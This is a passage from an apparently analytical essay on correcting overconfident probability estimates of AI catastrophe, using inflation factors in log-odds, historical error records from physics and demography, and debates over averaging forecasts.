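Answers of exactly zero remain a problem. Hanea and colleagues move extreme answers slightly away from the limit, and the size of that step is important for small probabilities of catastrophe. Replacing zero with one in a million instead of one in a billion moves the centre by 6.9 in log-odds, three times the half-width of estimate B.

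### An untestable assumption

The choice of scale is a modelling assumption. Howes notes that log-odds are one of many ways to map probabilities onto an unlimited scale, and that statisticians prefer them mostly for mathematical convenience. He quotes the sociologist Paul Allison's warning that this convenience does not make them more realistic than the alternatives.

One alternative is the probit scale, which replaces a probability with the point on a standard bell curve that has that much of the area below it. Like log-odds, it is unlimited in both directions and treats an event and its absence alike. With an inflation factor of 2, it puts the upper end of estimate B at 5.8%, compared with 9.1% in log-odds. With a factor of 3, the figures are 21% and 50%. The agreement among the three logarithmic scales is therefore weak evidence that they are correct. They agree because widening on any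 of them amounts to multiplying a small probability, which is not true of the probit scale.

No record of AI catastrophes could show which scale is right. Even if a catastrophe happened, we could not tell from it whether its probability had been 1% or 10%. Hanea and colleagues acknowledge a related criticism, that bounds on the probability of a unique event lack an operational definition. They add that many researchers see the main purpose of such bounds as improving the best estimate.

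Records of errors in other fields are of limited help in choosing a scale. Shlyakhter took his corrections from errors measured in ordinary units and assumed they would also apply to logarithms. For precise measurements, the two scales give practically the same result. The recommended value for the mass of the electron in 1961 was wrong by 3.3 times its stated standard error on either scale, because the error was less than 0.01% of the mass. Such cases cannot show how to widen a range that extends a factor of ten in each direction.

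Experiments on rare events with known frequencies, such as the one on deaths from stings, could provide better evidence. If people's errors were about equally large in both directions in log-odds but lopsided on the probit scale, that would favour log-odds. But such experiments could not distinguish log-odds from log-hazard, because the two differ only when probabilities are large.

Until such evidence exists, log-odds are a reasonable default for estimates A and B. They match the way the assessors expressed their uncertainty, and they cannot produce an impossible value. An analyst can repeat the calculation on another scale to see whether the decision changes. With an inflation factor of 2, the upper end of estimate B exceeds a limit of 1% on every scale considered here. If the limit is 5%, the whole range stays below it only when widened in percentage points.

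## Choosing the size of the inflation factor

Analysts choose the inflation factor by checking past estimates that had a stated uncertainty and whose true values are now known. They divide each estimate's error by the standard deviation stated at the time. If the stated uncertainties were right and the errors followed a bell curve, about 5% of the errors would exceed two standard deviations. An error as large as that in the 1961 estimate of the electron mass, which was off by 3.3 standard deviations, would occur about once in a thousand estimates. The more often large errors occur in the record, the larger the factor has to be.

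### The record of past misses

Shlyakhter began with physics, where researchers routinely report uncertainties and remeasure the same quantities with better instruments. He paired the earliest measurement of each quantity with the most recent one and treated the recent value as the true one. To make this reasonable, he kept only pairs in which the recent uncertainty was at most a quarter of the old one. This left 79 pairs for the masses and lifetimes of elementary particles, 185 for the magnetic moments of atomic nuclei, and 76 for neutron scattering lengths, which describe how nuclei deflect neutrons.

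In these data, 15 to 30% of the misses exceeded two standard deviations, three to six times as many as expected under a bell curve. About 5% exceeded four standard deviations, compared with an expected rate of about 1 in 16,000.

Shlyakhter found that errors in routine measurements were distributed much like those in nuclear physics. He used about 200 pairs of results from soil samples that were measured again at the request of lawyers in a dispute over a former uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio. According to *Statistics of Past Errors as a Source of Safety Factors*, the original analysts had overlooked one source of error, the yield of the chemical procedure that leached the uranium out of the soil, so their stated uncertainty did not include it.

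Physicists also remained overconfident as they gained experience. Successive measurements of the neutron's lifetime came closer to the modern value, but physicists reduced their stated uncertainties too. Shlyakhter found that the errors did not shrink relative to those uncertainties.

Forecasts did worse than measurements. Shlyakhter and Daniel Kammen compared United Nations projections from the early 1970s with countries' actual populations in 1985. Shlyakhter also examined official projections, made in 1983, 1985 and 1987, of American energy production and consumption in 1990. The 1987 projections had somewhat smaller errors than the 1983 ones, but the forecasters had also narrowed their ranges, so errors that were large relative to the range were about as common. By this measure, projections for whole sectors of the economy were no more reliable than those for individual parts.

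### From the misses to a factor

For the physical measurements, Shlyakhter rejected the simplest correction, which is to give the bell curve a larger standard deviation and so use a single factor at every confidence level. It fitted very poorly because a bell curve wide enough to match the largest misses does not match the many small ones.

In his model, each error follows a bell curve whose true standard deviation is the stated one multiplied by an unknown factor, t. He assumed that assessors are overconfident, so t is never below 1. Above 1, t follows half of a bell curve, whose width is a parameter, u. If u is zero, every stated uncertainty is correct. The median true standard deviation is about 1.7 times the stated one if u is 1, and about 3 times if u is 3. Averaging over all values of t gives a distribution with a narrow centre and long tails, because a few assessors are very overconfident.

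The physical and environmental measurements fitted a u of about 1. The population projections fitted about 3 and the energy projections 3.4. For u of at least 1 and misses of at least three standard deviations, Shlyakhter gives a convenient approximation. The probability that a miss exceeds x stated standard deviations is about

exp(−x / (0.7u + 0.6)).

We get an inflation factor by setting this probability equal to the share of misses the confidence level allows. A 90% range allows 10%, so x = (0.7u + 0.6) × ln 10. With u = 1, x is 1.3 × 2.30, or 3.0 standard deviations. A 90% range on a bell curve extends 1.64 standard deviations either side of the centre, so the factor is 3.0/1.64, or 1.8. We calculate the other values the same way.

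| Confidence level | Half-width on a bell curve | Half-width needed, u = 1 | Factor (k), u = 1 | Half-width needed, u = 3 | Factor (k), u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.64 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 95% | 1.96 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| 99% | 2.58 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 12.4 | 4.8 |

The half-widths are in stated standard deviations. In *Uncertainties in Modeling Low Probability/High Consequence Events*, Shlyakhter and Kammen used the full curve to get factors of 1.9 and 4.1 for 95% ranges, so the approximation is close enough.

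The factor rises with the confidence level because the tails are longer than those of a bell curve. An analyst who takes a factor from a published table therefore has to check which level it is for. The ranges of estimates A and B are 90% intervals, for which the table gives 1.8 and 3.8. Rounding these to 2 and 4 makes them easier to work with but changes the results somewhat. For estimate B, a factor of 1.8 turns the odds factor of 10 into 63, while a factor of 2 turns it into 100.

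Shlyakhter advises analysts to use the record that most closely resembles their estimate. An estimate of AI catastrophe by 2100 is a forecast about society and technology, so it is much more like a population projection than a measurement of a neutron. That favours a factor of 4. An analyst who wants to claim only that AI forecasters are no better than physicists at judging their own errors can use a factor of 2 as a cautious correction. Shlyakhter used the value from physics in this way for sea level, where he had no record of past predictions, and called it a lower estimate.

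### Other records of overconfidence

Shlyakhter's physical data contain 340 pairs, a small sample for estimating how often rare misses occur. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear and particle physics, and comparisons between laboratories. He divided the difference between every two measurements of the same quantity by their combined uncertainty, so he did not need to know the true value.

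If the uncertainties were correct and the errors followed a bell curve, 95% of the differences would be below 1.96. The actual 95% limits were 3.5 for medicine, 3.7 for particle physics, 4.0 for nuclear physics and 9.0 for the comparisons between laboratories. Dividing by 1.96 gives inflation factors of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0 and 4.6. The physics factors agree well with Shlyakhter's, although Bailey used a different method and far more data. At 90% confidence, interpolating between Bailey's published values gives factors of about 1.6 for medicine and both branches of physics, and about 3.4 for the laboratory comparisons. On this record, a factor of 2 is slightly larger than necessary for a 90% range in physics.

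In the laboratory comparisons, several laboratories measure the same sample without knowing the expected value or the others' results. In physics, by contrast, measurements made close together in time agree better than those made far apart, which suggests that earlier results influence later ones. Bailey therefore treats the spread in such data as a lower bound on the true errors, since several measurements can agree and all be somewhat wrong.

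Bailey found that very large misses become rare more slowly than Shlyakhter's exponential curve implies, and points out that studies reporting exponential tails, including Shlyakhter's, had left out some measurements. The gap between the two is small at 90% confidence and large at 99%. In nuclear physics, 0.9% of differences exceeded ten combined uncertainties, so a 99% range would need a factor of between 3.5 and 4, where Shlyakhter's model gives 2.3. The exponential curve is therefore unreliable for estimating how likely an extreme probability is.

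Experiments on judgement give a similar spread of factors. When psychologists ask people for 90% ranges for quantities they don't know, the true value typically falls inside the range only 30 to 60% of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve, a range that contains the truth 60% of the time extends 0.84 standard deviations either side of the centre, and must be widened by a factor of 1.64/0.84, or about 2, to contain it 90% of the time. A range that contains the truth 30% of the time needs a factor of about 4.3. This is some evidence that factors of 2 and 4 are not peculiar to physics and demography, though most of these experiments used general-knowledge questions.

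Treating any inflation factor as a constant is risky because overconfidence varies. Lin and Bier (2008), in *A study of expert overconfidence*, analysed about 5,000 ranges that experts had given with 90% confidence for quantities whose true values were later known. They found significant differences in overconfidence between studies, experts and questions. A factor taken from the whole collection would therefore be too large for some of those experts and too small for others.

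### What could make the factor wrong

Shlyakhter removed the largest errors before fitting his curves. In the physical data, he dropped those beyond ten standard deviations, reasoning that they reflected major mistakes. He reports that the distribution of the remaining errors was stable when he varied the cut-off.

The exclusions have a much larger effect on the projections. Shlyakhter and Kammen dropped 31 of the 164 countries in the United Nations data, whose populations had missed the projection by ten or more standard deviations, in one case by about 300. They attributed these errors to unexpected migration, often of war refugees, to unreliable censuses and to politically motivated reporting. Because these countries make up 19% of the total, a 90% range that allowed for them would have to extend more than ten standard deviations from the centre, which requires a factor above 6.

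For energy forecasts, Shlyakhter excluded errors beyond 100 standard deviations, which made up about a quarter of the cases in each of the three years. Including them would raise the factor for a 90% range to more than 60. He argued that such errors could not come from uncertainty about the forecasting model's inputs, so the model itself must have been wrong.

A factor of 60 would be absurd for estimates A and B. Some of the extreme ratios probably arose because the energy forecasters had given very narrow ranges. Shlyakhter even had to leave out sectors where their high and low projections were the same, because there was no range to divide by. Someone who allows for a factor of ten in each direction has not made that mistake. Even so, a wrong model is an obvious danger with AI. The assessor in the earlier invented example considered only three models, and the truth could lie outside all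 of them. Factors of 2 and 4 allow for little more than misjudged uncertainty within a roughly correct picture.

Analysts also cannot assume that a very large error came from careless work. Bailey describes how, in 1996, a team at Germany's national metrology institute reported a value for Newton's gravitational constant that differed from the accepted value by 50 standard deviations. It took eight years to find the cause, which was a plausible but false assumption about one component of the apparatus.

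The inflation factor also depends on what confidence level the old ranges were meant to have. The United Nations gave high, medium and low projections without a confidence level, and Shlyakhter and Kammen assumed that the range from low to high was a 68% interval, which makes one standard deviation equal to half its width. According to the fitted curve, a range has to be 6.2 times as wide as the published one to contain 90% of the outcomes. If the demographers meant 68%, overconfidence accounts for a factor of 3.8, and the rest comes from moving to a higher confidence level. If they meant 90%, overconfidence accounts for the entire 6.2.

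The two authors acknowledge that their factors would have been larger if they had assumed a higher confidence level for the old projections, which they treated as 68% intervals. They nevertheless treated the current projections they wanted to correct as 95% intervals, to allow for what they hoped was an improvement in forecasting. Their example is the population of France in 2005, which the United Nations put at 58.9 million, with a range from about 58.0 to 59.7 million. Multiplying the distance from the estimate to each end of the range by 4.1 gave 55.2 to 62.1 million. If they had treated the United Nations range as a 68% interval too, the corrected 95% range would have been almost twice as wide.

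The way the old ranges were read and the exclusions both make the published factors smaller. The model's form makes them larger, because it does not allow for assessors who overstate their uncertainty. The economic forecasters in the New York Fed's analysis did so when forecasting less than a year ahead. A record full of such assessors would need a factor below 1, which Shlyakhter's curves cannot produce.

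Errors may also be larger in one direction than in the other. Shlyakhter obtained a better fit to the physical data when he analysed positive and negative errors separately, but he kept a single curve for simplicity. Errors in the energy projections were roughly symmetric, but nobody knows whether the same is true of small probability estimates of AI catastrophe. If assessors underestimate more severely than they overestimate, using the same factor on both sides makes the upper end of the range too low, and that is the end a regulator compares with the limit.

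Finally, a default factor widens a careful estimate as much as an average one. Shlyakhter accepts that this concern is legitimate, but replies that asking experts to judge the quality of every study is rarely feasible. Bailey's data show how much the appropriate factor can vary. When six leading national laboratories compared physical standards such as length and mass, the errors were close to a bell curve, and the fitted distribution implies a factor of about 1 for a 95% range. When the same laboratories analysed chemical samples, such as mercury in salmon, the factor was about 3. The staff were presumably just as careful in both cases, so the factor was probably larger because the task was harder. Estimating the probability of AI catastrophe is also one of the harder tasks, even for a careful assessor.

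### From measured quantities to probabilities

People later measured the quantities in all of these records, so the analyst can see how large each error was. But the outcome of a one-off event doesn't show how far off an estimate of its probability was.

Pooling many forecasts is of limited help in choosing the inflation factor. The factor is meant to correct for the scatter of individual estimates around the truth, but a count of outcomes can only show whether a forecaster's small probabilities are too high or too low overall, which is an error in the centre. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 1,000 unrelated events and ten of them happen. Every event may have had a probability of 1%. Or 900 may have been impossible and the other 100 may each have had a probability of 10%, which would also produce ten events on average. In the second case, the forecasts were right on average but each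 estimate was badly wrong.

Even testing the centre takes a lot of data. Suppose a forecaster gives 300 independent events a probability of 0.1% each, and none of them happens. If the real probability of each had been 1%, the chance of seeing no events would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So a clean record over 300 questions only just rules out that the forecaster's estimates were ten times too low. For forecasts of one in a million, the same test would take 300,000 questions. Forecasting tournaments can therefore provide some evidence about estimates of a few per cent, but very little about estimates as small as those the superforecasters gave for extinction through AI by 2030.

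Experiments on extreme confidence are one possible guide to the size of the factor. In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein had people choose answers to general-knowledge questions and state the odds that they were right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right about 73% of the time, which corresponds to odds of 2.7 to 1, so their log-odds should have been 1.0 instead of 4.6.

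The experiments are good evidence that people misuse extreme odds, but they cannot be used to set an inflation factor for a rare catastrophe. Applied directly to AI, their correction would turn an expert's odds of 100 to 1 against a catastrophe into a probability of about 27%. But the experiments used questions with two possible answers, one of which had to be right. A person who knows nothing about such a question will be wrong half the time, so overconfident people have true odds closer to even. Knowing nothing about a rare event does not make it 50% likely, and a person who is 99% sure that a particular house will not burn down this year may well be too pessimistic. The correction also moves only the central estimate and leaves the width of the range unknown.

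Atanasov's experiment on rare events such as deaths from stings offers a better starting point because the frequencies of these events have been measured. If the participants also stated ranges, an analyst could count the misses in log-odds and derive a factor for small probabilities directly. This would remove one difference between the existing records and estimates like A and B. However, people judging AI catastrophe would still lack a history comparable to the reports of actual deaths that inform judgments about stings.

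The transfer therefore rests on an analogy between tasks. Overconfidence of a broadly similar size appears in particle physics, soil chemistry, demography and laboratory experiments, which supports the analogy. Shlyakhter thought the similarity might come from common habits of thought, such as leaving out sources of error that seem negligible. If so, AI forecasters probably share them. He cautioned that data on past misunderstandings cannot prevent a misunderstanding of a significantly different situation, though they can give useful clues to the factor. The analogy gives fairly good grounds for a factor above 1 but much weaker grounds for choosing 4 over 3 or 6, so a decision that depends on that choice lacks solid support.

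### Applying the factor visibly

Because the size of the inflation factor is so uncertain, readers need to be able to remove it. Shlyakhter recommended that analysts first determine the uncertainty by a standard method, then apply the factor and state clearly what it is. For estimate A, an analyst would publish the central value of 1%, the stated odds factor of 3, the inflation factor of 2 and the resulting odds factor of 9. A reader who prefers an inflation factor of 1.5 can raise the original 3 to the power of 1.5, which gives 5.2.

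Shlyakhter also thought it was often better for experts to include a safety factor themselves than to leave it to decision-makers, since experts know their own work best. But an expert who has read about overconfidence may widen the range without saying so, and the analyst may then widen it again. If the assessor behind estimate B first thought of a factor of about 3.2 and doubled its logarithm to reach 10, a further inflation factor of 2 would make the half-width four times its original size. The analyst should therefore ask whether the stated range already includes such an allowance and, if so, request the range without it.

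## Computing the widened range and the expected probability

An analyst can compute the widened range from the odds at the central estimate, the odds factor r and the inflation factor k. Computing the expected probability also requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. For estimates A and B, k is 2 or 4, the rounded factors for 90% ranges from Shlyakhter's physical measurements and from the population projections.

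### The working rule

Multiplying the half-width in log-odds by k raises the odds factor to the power k, because k × ln r equals ln(r^k). The analyst can therefore work in odds and leave out the logarithms:

upper odds = central odds × r^k

lower odds = central odds ÷ r^k

Odds of o correspond to a probability of o/(1 + o).

The rule also works for a lopsided range if each side has its own odds factor. Suppose an assessor gives a central estimate of 1% with a range from 0.5% to 5%. The odds at the upper end are 5.2 times the central odds, and the central odds are 2.0 times those at the lower end. With an inflation factor of 2, the upper factor becomes 27 and the lower factor becomes 4.0. The central estimate stays at 1%, and the widened range runs from 0.25% to 22%.

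### Estimates A and B, line by line

Estimate A has central odds of 1/99 and an odds factor of 3. With an inflation factor of 2, the combined factor is 3², or 9. Multiplying 1/99 by 9 gives upper odds of 1/11, a probability of 1/12, or 8.3%. Dividing by 9 gives lower odds of 1/891, a probability of 1/892, or 0.11%. With an inflation factor of 4, the combined factor is 3⁴, or 81. The upper odds are then 81/99, or 9/11, a probability of 9/20, or 45%. The lower odds are 1/8,019, a probability of 1/8,020, or 0.012%.

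Estimate B has central odds of 1/999 and an odds factor of 10. An inflation factor of 2 gives a combined factor of 100. The upper odds are 100/999, which is a probability of 100/1,099, or 9.1%. The lower odds are 1/99,900, or 0.001%. An inflation factor of 4 gives a combined factor of 10,000. The upper odds are 10,000/999, or about 10 to 1 in favour of a catastrophe, which is a probability of 91%. The lower odds are 1/9,990,000, or 0.00001%.

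| | Combined factor (r^k) | Half-width in log-odds | Range in log-odds | Range in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, as stated | 3 | 1.10 | −5.69 to −3.50 | 0.34% to 2.9% |
| A, k = 2 | 9 | 2.20 | −6.79 to −2.40 | 0.11% to 8.3% |
| A, k = 4 | 81 | 4.39 | −8.99 to −0.20 | 0.012% to 45% |
| B, as stated | 10 | 2.30 | −9.21 to −4.60 | 0.01% to 0.99% |
| B, k = 2 | 100 | 4.61 | −11.51 to −2.30 | 0.001% to 9.1% |
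| B, k = 4 | 10,000 | 9.21 | −16.12 to 2.30 | 0.00001% to 91% |

All six are 90% ranges around an unchanged central estimate, and the last one excludes almost nothing. If population projections are a fair guide to how well people judge their own ignorance about AI, then a regulator learns very little about the probability from "0.1%, give or take a factor of ten". A regulator who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt either the comparison with population projections or the assumption that log-odds remain the right scale for ranges this wide.

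With the unrounded factors of 1.8 and 3.8, the upper ends are 6.8% and 40% for estimate A, and 5.9% and 86% for estimate B.

### The effect of the stated width

Estimate B's central value is a tenth of estimate A's, but the upper end of its widened range is higher at both inflation factors in the table. Swapping the two odds factors shows why. The percentages below are the upper ends of the ranges.

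| Central estimate | Odds factor (r) | As stated | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 2.9% | 8.3% | 45% |
| 1% | 10 | 9.2% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 0.30% | 0.89% | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.99% | 9.1% | 91% |

The inflation factor, k, is an exponent on the odds factor and does not change the central odds. Doubling the central odds therefore doubles the upper odds for any k, while doubling the odds factor multiplies the upper odds by 2^k, which is 4 when k is 2 and 16 when k is 4. The more overconfident the analyst believes assessors to be, the more the result depends on the width they stated rather than on their central estimate.

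Going from estimate A to estimate B divides the central odds by about 10 and raises the odds factor from 3 to 10. At an inflation factor of k = 2, the larger odds factor multiplies the upper odds by (10/3)², or about 11, which slightly outweighs the drop in the central odds. At k = 4, it multiplies them by about 123. The two upper ends are equal at k ≈ 1.92, so with Shlyakhter's unrounded value of 1.8, estimate A has the higher upper end. An analyst should not read much into which estimate has the higher upper end at k = 2, because a small change in k reverses the order.

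This dependence is awkward because assessors choose the odds factor with much less care than the central estimate. They may debate whether a risk is 0.1% or 1%, then add "a factor of ten" with little thought. The dependence also favours assessors who admit to less doubt. If two people know equally little about AI and give the same central estimate, but one says "a factor of 3" and the other "a factor of 10", the same inflation factor gives the first a far lower upper end. A narrow range may reflect greater knowledge or just overconfidence, so an analyst should ask what evidence supports it before relying on the result.

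### The expected probability

Widening raises the average but does not change the median, because equal steps in log-odds are unequal steps in probability. With an inflation factor of 2, the range for estimate A extends 2.20 either side of the centre in log-odds. In probability, the step up adds 7.3 percentage points and the step down subtracts only 0.9. If the true value were equally likely to be at either end, its average would be 4.2%, although the midpoint in log-odds still corresponds to 1%.

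The expected probability averages over the whole distribution, so the analyst has to assume a shape. The usual choice is a bell curve in log-odds. Its 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the centre, so the standard deviation is

σ = k × ln r / 1.645.

For estimate A with an inflation factor of 2, the standard deviation in log-odds is 2.20/1.645, or 1.34. The expected probability has no simple exact formula, but an analyst can approximate it in a spreadsheet by taking a thousand evenly spaced percentiles of the bell curve, converting each from log-odds to a probability and averaging the results.

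When nearly all the plausible probabilities are small, the expected probability is about the central estimate multiplied by e^(σ²/2). For estimate A as stated, σ is 0.67 and this shortcut gives a multiplier of 1.25, which is almost exactly right. But the exponent grows with the square of the inflation factor, and the shortcut ignores the ceiling of 100%. For estimate B, it gives 5.0% instead of the correct 2.0% with an inflation factor of 2, and an impossible value of more than 6,000 with a factor of 4.

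| Expected probability | As stated | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate A (median 1%), bell curve | 1.2% | 2.2% | 7.6% |
| Estimate A, heavier tails | 1.3% | 2.4% | 7.0% |
| Estimate B (median 0.1%), bell curve | 0.26% | 2.0% | 12% |
| Estimate B, heavier tails | 0.37% | 2.5% | 9.9% |

For estimate B, an inflation factor of 2 makes the expected probability 20 times the median, and a factor of 4 makes it 120 times the median. At a factor of 2, most of the expected probability comes from the top 5% of the distribution, where the true value is above 9.1% and averages about 27%. This part contributes 1.4 of the 2.0 percentage points. The true value has only about a 14% chance of exceeding the expected probability.

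The rows labelled "heavier tails" use a double exponential curve instead of the bell curve. It has the same median and 90% range, but a sharper peak and longer tails. Long tails are realistic, given the errors in Shlyakhter's and Bailey's records. The change raises the average when the upper end of the range is low, because extreme values that the bell curve nearly rules out now add to it. At an inflation factor of 4, the change lowers the average. The upper ends are already at 45% and 91%, so the longer tails add little, while the sharper peak puts more of the distribution close to the median.

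Other shapes could move the figures much further. For estimate B with an inflation factor of 2, the median and 90% range alone only narrow the expected probability to between 0.5% and 9.1%. It would be 0.5% if every value were as small as the median and range permit, and 9.1% if every value were as large as they permit, including a 5% chance that catastrophe is certain. Both cases are far-fetched, but they show how much the 2.0% figure depends on the assumed curve.

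An analyst who cannot choose between two inflation factors can average the expected probabilities they produce. With equal weight on factors of 2 and 4, the average on the bell curve is 4.9% for estimate A and 7.0% for estimate B. The ends of the ranges cannot be averaged this way, so the analyst should report both ranges.

### Which number to report

If the median is 0.1% and the expected probability is 2.0%, a regulator needs to know which of the two is "the" probability. Readers of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by Alex Bates, disagreed over a similar question. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft lists the essay among the third-prize winners and adds that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

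Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. They gave probabilities for six steps that must all happen for an AI system beyond human control to cause an existential catastrophe. For example, the average estimate was 72.8% that safe systems would prove much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones, and 57.0% that such an unsafe system would go on to disempower humanity permanently. Multiplying the six averages gave 18.7%. When asked directly for the overall probability, respondents gave an average of 23.2%.

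To see how far uncertainty about each step spreads the result, Bates then wrote a program that picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together, repeating this 5,000 times. A single low answer makes the whole product low, and no high answer can make up for it, because even an answer of 100% leaves the product unchanged. More than half of the products were below 3%. Bates averaged the log-odds of all 5,000 products and converted the average back to a probability, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. He reported the result, about 1.6%, as the best estimate of the risk.

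The ordinary average of the same 5,000 products was 9.65%. Commenters argued that bets should use this average, and Bates's distribution supports them. It gives a 7.6% chance to worlds where the risk exceeds 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall probability of catastrophe, which therefore cannot be 1.6%.

One commenter proposed a bet whose chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. It pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. The average chance of winning is 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average and is worth taking. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a chance of about 9%, which implies an average loss of about $11, so someone who relied on it would turn the bet down.

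Another comment shows that the average can be found without the simulation. If the steps are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages. Multiplying the ordinary averages of the answers gives 9.74%, close to the simulated 9.65%. (The 18.7% is higher because Bates had already used geometric means of odds for the individual steps.) So uncertainty about independent steps makes low-risk worlds common without lowering the expected probability.

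The assumption that the steps were independent was disputed. Suppose one person gives 10% for each of six steps and another gives 99%. Their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%, but mixing their answers step by step gives an average of 2.6%. When Bates kept each respondent's six answers together, the ordinary average rose from about 9.6% to 17.3% and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%. He accepted that correlation between the steps was the main weakness of the method, but thought the effect was too small to overturn his conclusion about low-risk worlds.

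*Average probabilities, not log odds* makes the general case for the ordinary average. If two experts give 1% and 10%, and one of them is right but nobody knows which, the probability is 5.5%. Averaging the log-odds gives 3.2%. The post also shows that averaging log-odds can produce probabilities that do not add up to 100%. In its example, three experts consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging the log-odds gives every outcome about 32.5%, so the total is less than 100%.

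The replies to that post contain good counterexamples. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and the tenth person puts it at about one in ten, the ordinary average is about one in a hundred, which would make a cheap ticket look like a bargain. One commenter simulated well-calibrated experts who had followed the same stream of evidence up to different points. Averaging their log-odds did better than averaging their probabilities, because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from the experts who had seen the most evidence. The commenter noted that averaging log-odds also does better on single yes-or-no questions at Metaculus, a forecasting platform.

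These counterexamples concern combining forecasts from several people, where a confident forecast may be evidence that the forecaster knows something and an outlier may be a mistake. The widened range for estimate B instead describes one assessor's uncertainty about which model of the world is correct, so the overall probability is the weighted average across the models, as in the earlier three-model example. The commenters' argument therefore holds for widened ranges.

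Using the geometric mean would also hide the analyst's correction for overconfidence from a regulator who looked only at the resulting figure. Estimates A and B are symmetric in log-odds, so averaging the log-odds always returns the central estimate, which for estimate B is 0.1% at every inflation factor.

The expected probability depends most on the part of the distribution that the assessor knows least about. At an inflation factor of 4, the bell curve for estimate B gives an 11% chance that catastrophe is more likely than not. The assessor never said this and might reject it. It comes from stretching "a factor of ten" far beyond the values the assessor had in mind. Taken to its limit, this reasoning would make any poorly understood danger look serious just because nobody can rule it out. The expected probability of 12% should therefore carry much less weight than the 0.26% for the range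 as stated.

Bates replied that the distribution matters more than any single number and that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean. He has a point about the distribution. Someone who learns that a house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year may buy expensive insurance. If the risk is either 1% or 50%, depending on which electrician did the wiring, it makes more sense to find out which electrician it was. The average alone wouldn't show that this is worth doing. For estimate B with an inflation factor of 2, an analyst should publish the median of 0.1%, the range from 0.001% to 9.1% and the expected probability of 2.0%, and label each one.

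### A central estimate that is already an average

The most serious mistake in this computation is to treat a betting probability as a median and widen a range around it. A betting probability is an average, so it already accounts for the assessor's uncertainty. Widening a range around it and then averaging counts that uncertainty twice, which makes the result too high.

If the 0.1% in estimate B was a betting probability, the median of the bell curve is about 0.038%. A stated range of a factor of ten on either side of that median has an upper end of about 0.38%. The table shows three ways to apply an inflation factor of 2.

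| Treatment of the 0.1% | Median after widening | Upper end | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake it for the median | 0.1% | 9.1% | 2.0% |
| Convert it to a median, then widen | 0.038% | 3.6% | 0.96% |
| Widen, but hold the average at 0.1% | 0.0025% | 0.25% | 0.1% |

Mistaking the average for a median more than doubles both the upper end and the expected probability. The mistake has a smaller effect when the stated range is narrow. If the 1% in estimate A was an average, the correct median is 0.81%, and an inflation factor of 2 gives an upper end of 6.8% instead of 8.3%.

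In the third treatment, widening the distribution surprisingly lowers the upper end, from 0.38% to 0.25%. More extreme values would raise the average, so the median has to fall a long way to keep the average at 0.1%, and the upper end falls with the median.

The choice between the last two treatments depends on what the assessor's betting probability already includes. Some assessors get it by averaging over their stated range. If that range is too narrow, the average is too low, and the analyst should convert it to a median and then widen the range around it. Shlyakhter's records support this treatment because they measure how far the truth lay from the central estimates. Other assessors set their betting probability after considering that their range may be too narrow and that all their models may be wrong. Their 0.1% already includes the correction, so the analyst should use it unchanged.

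Asking the assessor is the only reliable way to tell these cases apart. To identify a median, the analyst can ask, "Do you think the true value is equally likely to be above or below your number?" To find out whether a betting probability still needs correcting, the analyst can ask, "Would your number change if you learned that people like you usually state ranges half as wide as they should?" If the assessor can't be reached, the analyst can compute the result both ways and publish both sets of figures.

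Bates's 9.65% is an average over thousands of simulated values, so its distance from the 1.6% already reflects the spread of those values. Using 9.65% as a central estimate and widening around it would count that spread twice.

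## Other corrections for overconfidence and how their results differ

Another way to correct for overconfidence by a factor of 2 is to divide the log-odds of the central estimate by 2. This turns the 1% in estimate A into 9.1% and the 0.1% in estimate B into 3.1%, whereas widening leaves both central estimates unchanged.

Widening is the right correction when assessors' ranges are too narrow. Dividing the log-odds is right when their probabilities are too extreme, a different error that needs different evidence. Analysts also sometimes allow for a flaw in the argument behind an estimate, or widen the inputs of a model instead of its result. For the same estimate, these corrections can give answers that differ by a factor of a hundred.

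### Pulling the estimate towards a reference value

Dividing the log-odds is a special case of linear recalibration, which Guthrie and Franck (2023), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, write as

recalibrated log-odds = γ × stated log-odds + ln δ.

The slope, γ, draws forecasts together if it is below 1 and spreads them apart if it is above 1. The shift, δ, moves them all up or down. If both equal 1, the forecasts don't change. Guthrie and Franck estimate both from past forecasts with known outcomes, choosing the values that make those outcomes most probable.

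A slope fitted to outcomes may be above 1. In the paper's main example, forecasts of home wins in ice hockey ranged from 26% to 78%. Accepting a slightly lower probability that the forecasts were well calibrated allowed a wider range, from 10% to 91%, which roughly doubles the log-odds at each end. An analyst who divides log-odds by 2 without any outcome data assumes the direction of the correction as well as its size.

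The analyst has also assumed a target. *Prefrontal mechanisms combining rewards and beliefs in human decision-making* and *Dissecting Bayes*, two studies of human judgement, use the same straight line in a form that makes the target visible:

recalibrated log-odds = γ × stated log-odds + (1 − γ) × log-odds of p₀.

The reference value p₀ is the only probability that the adjustment leaves unchanged, as *Prefrontal mechanisms combining rewards and beliefs in human decision-making* explains. With a slope of one half, every other estimate moves halfway towards p₀ in log-odds. Dividing the log-odds by 2 sets p₀ to 50%, because the log-odds of 50% are zero. The table shows the effect of other choices of p₀.

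| Reference value (p₀) | Estimate A (1%) becomes | Estimate B (0.1%) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.1% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.32% |
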